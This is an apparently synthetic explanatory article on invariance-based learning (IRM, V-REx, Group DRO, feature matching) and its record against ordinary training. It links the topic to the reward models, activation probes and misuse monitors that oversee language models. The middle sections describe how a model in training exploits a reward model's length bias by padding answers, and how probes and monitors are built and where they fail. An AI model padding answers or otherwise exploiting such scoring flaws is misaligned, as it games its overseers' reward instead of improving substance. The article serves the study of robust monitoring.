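# Invariance-based learning: why it often failed to beat ordinary training, and what that means for reward models, probes and monitors

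## What reward models, probes and monitors are asked to ignore

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making predictions that hold up in conditions absent from the training data. The methods take data from several sources, keep the relations between input and answer that are the same in every source, and discard those that vary. Their record has been disappointing, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) noted that ordinary training still looked like the state of the art on many such problems. A similar aim has since become important in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers there rely on models that judge text, and they want those judgments to depend on what a text says, not on its length or formatting.

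### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n examples, each an input x with a correct label y, ERM searches for the predictor f with the smallest average error on all of them pooled together:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not distinguish a right answer reached for a good reason from one reached by a trick. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neural network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

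In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on real photographs of cows. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow by the sea its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on images from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones.

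Each camera location is an *environment* (or domain), meaning one of several data sources that share a task but differ in some of their statistics. *Domain generalization* is learning from several environments to predict well in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose two environments, say two countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. We can add three assumptions: camels stand on sand in the same proportions, the pictures are split equally between the animals and between the countries, and a rule based on the animal's shape is right 83% of the time in both countries. A rule based on the background is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, or 85% on the pooled data, so ERM selects it over the shape rule. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the background rule is right 10% of the time, while the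 shape rule is still right 83% of the time.

The background here is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in training through a relation that can change or reverse elsewhere. Shape is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The change from 80% to 90% distinguishes the two, and pooling the pictures hides it. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the environments separate and searching for features on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. They named this method invariant risk minimization (IRM).

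### Models that judge text

A *reward model* learns from human preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, laid out the standard procedure. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A reward model learned to predict which of two responses a contractor would favor, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher scores. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model's training data was noisy. Training now has many more stages, and some rewards come from programs that check responses, such as answers to mathematics problems. Reward models are still used alongside these checks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human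 Feedback* (2025) describes how training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes checkable rewards with preference-based ones.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activations x₁, …, xₙ of a text's n tokens by one learned list of weights w and averages the results:

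score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises a flag. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. They use activations that the language model has to compute anyway, whereas having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of the service.

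A *monitor* is any system that watches a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or activations and flags a property of interest. A probe can serve as one, and so can a language model prompted to look for misuse. Kramár and colleagues combined the two by relying on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sending the cases in between to a language model. In one setup, these were about 8% of all cases.

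When a monitor makes a mistake, it misses or wrongly flags one text. A reward model's mistakes also shape the model being trained, because training shifts its responses toward whatever scores higher, including responses that the reward model wrongly scores too high.

### How a taste for length enters a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two responses into a probability that a judge picks A:

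P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.127. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.127. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

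Now take 100 comparisons in which the longer answer won 60 times. That is a realistic figure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that "always pick the longer answer" matched the recorded preference 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time on three public datasets. Suppose that the only thing the reward model can do is add a bonus b to the longer answer. Its average loss is then

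−0.6 · log σ(b) − 0.4 · log σ(−b)

With no bonus, the loss is 0.693. A bonus of 1 increases it to 0.713, because it raises the loss on the 40 comparisons that the shorter answer won by more than it lowers the loss on the other 60. The loss is lowest at b = log(60/40) ≈ 0.405, where it is 0.673. The reduction from 0.693 is small, but ERM still learns this bonus because it minimizes the loss.

A real reward model can use more than length, but it still learns a length bonus from comparisons where it detects no difference in quality. Suppose the model detects an error in the losing answer in half of the comparisons, while in the other half it detects no such difference and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A large bonus for correctness accounts for the comparisons with a detected error, so they have almost no effect on b. The remaining comparisons bring b to 0.405, as before.

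The next stage of training amplifies the 60:40 tilt. A language model gains the 0.405 every time it lengthens an answer without losing points elsewhere, so a mild tendency in the data becomes a constant incentive to write longer answers. On one of the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 during this stage.

More data would not help in the example, because 60 million wins in 100 million comparisons give the same b. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case for a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Even when human preferences depend only on the features that matter, a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. It may predict the winner directly, as when chosen answers are longer on average. It may also correlate with quality and so gain some of quality's predictive power,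 as when thorough answers tend to be long. Both effects come from the distribution of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove them.

### Two demands on the same verdict

*Presentation* means the features of a text that should not change the verdict on it, such as formatting or tone. *Substance* is what the verdict should be based on: correctness, helpfulness, honesty or intent, depending on the task. A good reward model, probe or monitor must keep the same verdict when only the presentation changes and change it when the substance changes.

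Each demand has its own kind of test. One uses *label-preserving pairs*, which are two versions of a text that differ only in presentation. *DynaCF* (2026) builds such pairs by rewriting the chosen response in a comparison to neutralize its formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping its content. It then measures how much the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes, and whether the order flips. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a benchmark of 28 transformations designed to preserve meaning, one of which only puts quotation marks around the prompt and responses. It reports large drops in reward-model accuracy even under minor edits.

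The two items in a *label-changing pair* differ in substance, so they must get different verdicts, even if they look similar on the surface. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests look very much like ordinary requests from people who defend computer systems.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes cases where the two demands conflict. It contains correct and incorrect responses in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and pairs every style of correct response with every style of incorrect response. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on these pairs. The model picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, which is below chance, when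 the incorrect response had the richer style.

A reward model can easily be stable but useless. If it gives every response a score of zero, no change of length, tone or formatting will affect the score, and both of the quantities that *DynaCF* records will be zero, which is a perfect result. But the model will also assign every comparison a probability of one half, its loss will stay at 0.693, and a language model in training can learn nothing from it. A monitor that never raises a flag is also stable but useless. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, in prediction generally, a rule that uses no features is invariant across environments but predicts poorly.

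Milder versions of the constant score are harder to spot. Dividing every score of a biased reward model by ten makes reformatting a response move its score only a tenth as far, but it leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, with all its mistakes. A small shift under rewording therefore means little unless it is compared with the shift that a real error in the response produces.

### Where presentation ends

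Which features count as presentation depends on the task. Lists are a fairly clear case. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer that names three health benefits of exercise in a sentence with one that gives the same three as a numbered list. The two should get the same score for accuracy, but the list may deserve a higher score for usefulness to the reader. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, people chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it.

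People disagree about whether reward models should ignore the length of a mathematical proof. A proof that skips a necessary step is shorter than the full proof and worse, while one that explains everything twice is longer and no better, so extra length can be substance or padding. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires reward models to ignore length only when correctness is held fixed. It tests this on school mathematics, with correct solutions of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. This works where the final answer settles whether a solution is correct. In a proof, two competent graders may disagree about whether a paragraph is padding or a necessary justification, and they must settle that disagreement before they can hold correctness fixed. Wrongly discounting length can increase errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments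 in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### From cows to comparisons

The problem in reward models is similar enough to the cows and camels example that researchers describe it in the same terms. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) divides what a reward model can read in a response into spurious attributes, such as verbosity and an agreeable tone, and features that generalize. It names invariant risk minimization among the earlier remedies for this kind of problem, and adds that such remedies need data with the spurious attributes labeled, which is hard to obtain for human preferences.

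The parallel with image classification is imperfect in two ways. First, a cow is a cow on any background, but the length of an answer may have swayed the person who labeled it. If annotators everywhere share that bias, the link between length and preference is the same in every environment, and comparing environments will not expose it. Second, text is easier to edit than photographs. A language model can rewrite an answer in a plainer style in seconds, producing the label-preserving pairs that a collection of photographs lacks.

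The poor record of invariance methods on images is evidence about the alignment versions, but it doesn't show that they will fail. The image methods can fail for several reasons: the training environments may be too few or too alike, a predictor may satisfy the training penalty without becoming invariant, training may remove useful information along with the spurious, and researchers may have no sound way to choose among trained models without data from the new conditions. How much the image results tell us about alignment depends on which of these causes are also present when the predictor is a reward model, a probe or a monitor.

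## Different meanings of invariance and the training methods built on them

So far, an invariant feature has meant one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. A training method needs a more exact definition of what to hold constant, and researchers have chosen different quantities: the distribution of the features, the best classifier on top of them, the error, or the output when one attribute of an example changes. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows that these choices can produce different predictors from the same data.

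### Colored MNIST in two bits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they built from MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped each label with probability 0.25, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. Then they colored each image red or green to match its label, with an error rate of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Like the grass behind the cows, color predicts the label better than shape does during training, but its relationship to the label reverses in the test environment. A network trained with ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below a network that saw only gray images (73.5% and 73.0%).

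Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduced this problem to two bits in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ stands for the digit and differs from Y with probability α. The bit X₂ stands for the color and differs from Y with probability β. An environment is a pair (α, β), and the training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). The loss is ½(prediction − Y)².

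Under this loss, the best prediction for an input is the average of Y over all examples with that input. ERM pools the two environments, which gives an average β of 0.15. Both bits are then +1 with probability 0.75 · 0.85 = 0.6375 if Y = +1, and with probability 0.25 · 0.15 = 0.0375 if Y = −1. The average of Y, and so the ERM prediction, is

(0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.8889

If the digit bit is +1 and the color bit is −1, the same calculation gives

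(0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) = −0.3077

The other two predictions are mirror images of these. In all four cases, the sign of the prediction matches the color.

Now suppose the color relation flips, so that β = 0.9. ERM predicts the wrong sign 90% of the time. Its loss is the sum, over the four ways in which the bits can agree or disagree with Y, of each case's probability times its loss:

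0.075 · 0.0062 + 0.675 · 0.8550 + 0.025 · 0.2396 + 0.225 · 1.7840 = 0.985

A rule that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5.

### Matching the distribution of features

One family of methods comes from domain adaptation, where developers have labeled data from one environment and only unlabeled data from another. They train the network so that its features Φ(X), the internal numbers from which it makes its prediction, have the same distribution in both environments e and e′:

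P_e(Φ(X)) = P_e′(Φ(X))

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) developed. It has three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, which guesses from the features which environment an example came from. The domain classifier learns to guess well, while the feature extractor learns to minimize

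loss(label) − λ · loss(domain)

so it gains when the domain classifier does badly. A single extra layer achieves this. It passes the features forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the training signal from the domain classifier by −λ. If even the best possible domain classifier can only guess, the distributions match.

Other methods measure the mismatch directly. *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds a penalty on the difference between the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the d features in the two environments:

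(1 / 4d²) · ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

where the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty can reach zero while the distributions still differ, because, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges, it captures second-order statistics only. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is stricter. It takes a large class of smooth functions and finds the one whose average differs most between the two environments. If the class is rich enough, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

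In the two-bit problem, the pair (X₁, X₂) fails this test because the bits agree 70% of the time in one training environment and 65% in the other. The color bit X₂ passes on its own because it is +1 half the time in both environments. The digit bit X₁ also passes, but color has the lower training error, so exact matching selects color. The resulting rule predicts 0.7 · X₂ and has a loss of 1.305 after the flip, which is worse than ERM.

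The class-conditional version of DANN, C-DANN, matches the features separately within each class:

P_e(Φ(X) | Y = y) = P_e′(Φ(X) | Y = y) for each label y

This excludes color, because among examples with Y = +1, the color bit is +1 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The digit bit is +1 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that class-conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. They add that it would fail if some digits were more common in one environment than in another, because the distribution of a good feature would then change too.

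### From causal prediction to IRM

IRM descends from a statistical method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that if we know all the direct causes of Y, the distribution of Y given those causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. In the linear case, they assume that some set S of variables satisfies one equation in every environment e:

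Yᵉ = μ + γ · X_Sᵉ + εᵉ

The noise ε must be independent of the variables in S and have the same distribution in every environment. The variables in S can vary freely between environments.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests this condition for every possible set of variables and returns only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the true set passes with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the method returns no variables outside it. With only one environment, the empty set passes, so the method returns nothing.

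In one example, researchers disabled genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in those experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set fails. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the two distributions no longer differed significantly, so the set containing only YPL273W passes.

This procedure does not suit images. Thirty variables already have more than a billion subsets, and no subset of pixels is the cause of a label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the search over subsets with learned features Φ. They also relaxed the condition on the noise, because Y can be noisier in one environment than in another without any change in the best prediction rule. IRM requires only that the average label for given features be the same:

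E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h] for every value h that occurs in both environments

For the usual losses, this is equivalent to the existence of one classifier w on top of Φ that is optimal in every environment. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ for the predictor that computes the features and then applies w, the IRM problem is:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

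subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower R_e than w

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint requires a separate minimization in each environment.

The two-bit problem has so few possible features that we can check them one by one. If Φ keeps both bits, the average of Y when both are +1 is 0.929 in one training environment and 0.846 in the other, so the constraint fails. If Φ keeps only the color, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and it fails again. If Φ keeps only the digit, the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both. IRM therefore predicts 0.5 when X₁ = +1 and −0.5 when X₁ = −1, with a loss of

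0.75 · ½ · 0.5² + 0.25 · ½ · 1.5² = 0.375

The rule doesn't use color, so its loss is 0.375 for any β, including 0.9. ERM has lower losses in training, 0.167 and 0.269, but a much higher loss after the flip.

### Deriving the IRMv1 penalty

A neural network has too many possible features to check like this, and solving an inner minimization at every training step would be slow. In five steps, Arjovsky and colleagues turned the constraint into a penalty that is easy to compute.

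1. **Replace the constraint with a penalty.** The objective becomes Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)], where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this matters relative to the error.

2. **Choose D.** For a linear classifier with squared loss, the optimal weights in environment e are w_e = E[ΦᵀΦ]⁻¹ E[ΦᵀY]. The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e, but it behaves badly. As the features' dependence on a spurious variable shrinks toward zero, w_e compensates with an ever larger weight, so the penalty jumps exactly where the invariant solution lies. Multiplying through by E[ΦᵀΦ] removes the inverse and gives D = ‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖². This version is smooth, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal.

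3. **Fix w.** Halving all the features and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but makes D smaller. Training could repeat this trick and drive the penalty toward zero without learning anything. Since any change in w can be absorbed into Φ, the solution is to hold w at a constant value.

4. **Make w the number 1.** For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single fixed number is enough. Φ then outputs the prediction itself.

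5. **Write D as a gradient.** With one output and the loss ½(wΦ − Y)², the expression inside the bars in step 2 is E[Φ²]w − E[ΦY]. This is the derivative of R_e with respect to w. A derivative exists for other losses too, so the same formula covers them.

The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. If the predictor is invariant, no such rescaling reduces the error in any environment.

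The ERM solution of the two-bit problem fails this check. Its derivative is −0.042 where color is 90% reliable and +0.042 where color is 80% reliable. Its predictions are too small in magnitude in the first environment, where the best multiplier is 1.07, and too large in the second, where the best multiplier is 0.92. For the rule 0.5 · X₁, both derivatives are zero.

A rule of the form a·X₁ + b·X₂ has zero penalty when its derivative is zero in both training environments, which requires b(a − 1) = 0 and a² + b² = a/2. Only 0.5 · X₁ and the rule that always predicts 0 satisfy both equations. The error term in the objective favors 0.5 · X₁, which has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always predicting 0. Kamath and colleagues confirm that the simplified problem has the same solution as full IRM here, but they also show that the solutions differ when the digit is 90% reliable.

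### Equal errors, or the smallest worst error

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which holds the error itself constant. It adds a penalty on the variance of the error across environments:

minimize Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f))

For a rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, the losses in the two training environments differ by 0.1 · b(2 − a). They are equal only if b = 0 or a = 2, and with a = 2 the loss is at least 1.5. As λ grows, V-REx therefore approaches 0.5 · X₁, the same rule as IRM. The objective ranks this rule above the ERM solution only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 120. On the full Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test environment, although some scores in that comparison came from settings tuned on the test environment.

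Equalizing errors across environments is still a different goal from learning an invariant classifier. Suppose one source of preference data contains near-ties, where the best possible prediction is 0.5, and another contains clear cases, where it is 0.88. A reward model that predicts both perfectly has an average loss of 0.693 on the near-ties and 0.367 on the clear cases. This model satisfies the IRM condition, but V-REx penalizes the difference in loss and may reduce it by making the model worse on the clear cases. The V-REx paper acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted environment from a noisy one. But V-REx can help when only the mix of inputs changes between environments, a case in which IRM has no expected advantage over ERM.

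Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) often appears alongside these methods, but it imposes no invariance. It minimizes the error of whichever group g is worst off:

minimize max_g R_g(f)

If the groups in the two-bit problem are the two training environments, the worse one is β = 0.2. Group DRO then fits that environment alone, and color still determines the sign of every prediction. The table compares the rules each method produces when it achieves its goal exactly. The first two columns of numbers are the predictions for X₁ = +1, and the rest are losses.

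| Method | X₂ = +1 | X₂ = −1 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Feature matching (DANN, MMD) | 0.700 | −0.700 | 0.185 | 0.325 | 1.305 |
| Group DRO | 0.846 | −0.143 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| C-DANN, IRM, V-REx | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The result for Group DRO depends on how we draw the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. In their Waterbirds data, which places photographs of birds on new backgrounds, the smallest of the four groups is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training images. If we likewise divide the two-bit data by label and color, any reliance on color raises the error in the groups where color misleads, so Group DRO also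 arrives at 0.5 · X₁. This requires recording the spurious attribute for every training example, whereas IRM and V-REx require only the environment each example came from.

Group DRO also needs a model that can't fit its training data perfectly. If every training error is zero, so is the worst group's, and the objective no longer differs from ERM's. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on celebrity photos, with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Both scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

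### Changing one attribute of one example

All of these methods compare groups of examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for a single example instead. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that switching Z alone never changes the prediction of f:

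f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A label-preserving pair is an attempt to write down X(z) and X(z′). Counterfactual invariance is therefore the closest of these definitions to what developers want from a reward model, which is to give the same answer the same score when its style changes. It doesn't require several environments.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of the definition that they could check without pairs. Which consequence applies depends on how the data arose. When the label comes first and shapes the text, as when reviewers decide on a star rating and then write a review to explain it, a counterfactually invariant prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. When the text comes first, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful, the prediction must be independent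 of Z overall if Z and the label are linked only because a hidden factor influences both. Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition with an MMD penalty, computed within each label (conditional) or on all the data (marginal).

Using the wrong penalty can discourage a model from learning the correct rule. In the two-bit problem, the label comes first and both bits depend on it, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With β = 0.1, this shared dependence makes the digit bit +1 in 70% of examples with color +1 and in 30% of those with color −1. The marginal penalty would therefore penalize the correct rule, 0.5 · X₁. The conditional penalty would not, because digit and color are independent within each label.

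Experiments on Amazon reviews showed the same pattern. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial signal in common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx", then switched the signal to see whether predictions changed. The best model with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and accuracy fell greatly. On another task where the label came first, with sentiment as the unwanted attribute, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

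Preference data resemble the helpfulness votes, because annotators read the responses before they choose, but this does not settle which penalty to use. The conditional penalty is correct if longer answers win only because of how the dataset was filtered, and the marginal penalty is correct if a hidden common cause links length and preference. Developers may not know which applies. A model that passes either check may still not be invariant, because independence across a dataset is a weaker condition than an unchanged output for each text. Training on pairs of original and rewritten texts avoids both problems by penalizing the difference f(x) − f(x′) directly, but only if the rewriting changes nothing except the intended attribute.

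### An invariant output from features that still reveal the attribute

A predictor's output can be stable across groups even though its internal features still identify the group. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) measured this in a detector that distinguishes real photographs of faces from fakes. They defined six groups by gender and skin tone and trained the detector with the IRMv1 penalty and terms that directly equalize how often it flags faces from each group. The share of real faces it wrongly flagged as fake differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between groups, compared with 24.1 points for a standard detector.

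They then trained a linear classifier to guess a person's group from the detector's features. It was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for always guessing the most common group. A classifier trained on the features of PG-FDD, an earlier detector designed for fairness, was right only 22.1% of the time, even though PG-FDD's error rates differed far more between groups.

This happens because IRMv1's penalty depends only on the final output, so the earlier layers can carry any information that the output does not use. The training objective also included other terms, which makes it hard to say how much IRMv1 contributed to the equal error rates, but the gap between the features and the output exists whatever the cause.

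The two-bit problem contains the opposite case. If a network keeps only the color bit, its features don't reveal which of the two training environments an example came from, but its output depends only on color. So even if a probe can read a response's length from a reward model's activations, length may not affect the score. To find out whether it does, we have to change the length, keep the content the same and compare the scores.

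## How invariance methods compared with ordinary training

IRM's loss after the color flip is less than half of ERM's on the two-bit problem, which researchers designed around a spurious feature that reverses. But on photographs, medical images and ordinary text, ERM has usually matched the invariance methods and has sometimes beaten them by a wide margin.

### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalization tested their methods with different networks, data and ways of choosing hyperparameters (settings that training does not learn, such as the penalty weight λ). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing the methods under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want IRM to do badly.

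Two of DomainBed's seven image datasets are versions of MNIST, one with colored digits and one with rotated digits. The other five contain natural variation. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are four of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap locations. Seven of the nine algorithms are ERM, IRM, Group DRO, DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD. The other two are Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG, which practices generalizing from some training environments to others.

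For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each held-out environment. They ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameter settings, initial weights and data splits each time, because lucky settings can make a method look good. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

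The table gives average accuracy (%) in the held-out environments for models chosen using held-out data from the training environments. The last column also includes Rotated MNIST, on which every method scores about 98%.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
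| CORAL | 51.7 | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | 51.9 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by a significant margin. CORAL led ERM by 0.2 points. IRM trailed ERM by a full point, but nearly all of that gap came from DomainNet, and its average on the other four natural datasets was within 0.2 points of ERM's. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) later reported averages on the five natural datasets of 64.2% for ERM, 64.5% for CORAL and 58.8% for MMD. MMD's average was low mostly because it scored 23.4% on DomainNet, with an error of 9.5 points, where Gulrajani and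 Lopez-Paz had measured 39.4%. Because a rerun can change one method's score on a dataset by 16 points, a lead of 0.2 or 0.3 points is weak evidence that a method is better than ERM.

ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list such results. They suspected that the gain came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes during training) and careful tuning. They said competing methods might outperform ERM with the same techniques.

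### WILDS

DomainBed's tasks are somewhat artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves remarked that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labeled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as using a tumor detector at a new hospital. It includes only datasets where the shift clearly hurts ERM. The tumor detector scored 93.2% on new slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. Where there was enough data to check, a model trained on both the old and the new conditions did well on both, so the new data were not simply harder.

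They then compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The measure differs by row, but higher is always better.

| Dataset | Task and shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | tumors, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | genetic changes in cells, new lab batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
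| FMoW | land use, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon | review ratings, new users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it. Some of these differences are unreliable. On Camelyon17, for example, scores varied by six to eight points between runs of the same method. The gaps on iWildCam and RxRx1 are far too large for such variation to explain.

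CivilComments is the exception, but the gain there has little to do with invariance. Models are scored on the demographic group where they do worst, and that group is rare in the training data. The implementations of CORAL and IRM happened to sample comments from rare groups more often, and Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to this resampling.

### IRM on a language task

Most of this evidence comes from images, while reward models and monitors read text. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Datasets for this task contain known shortcuts. Negation words are more common in hypotheses that contradict their premise, and a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it.

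Their first experiment used one-letter "sentences" with an added letter that matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test, the added letter always matched the wrong label. ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

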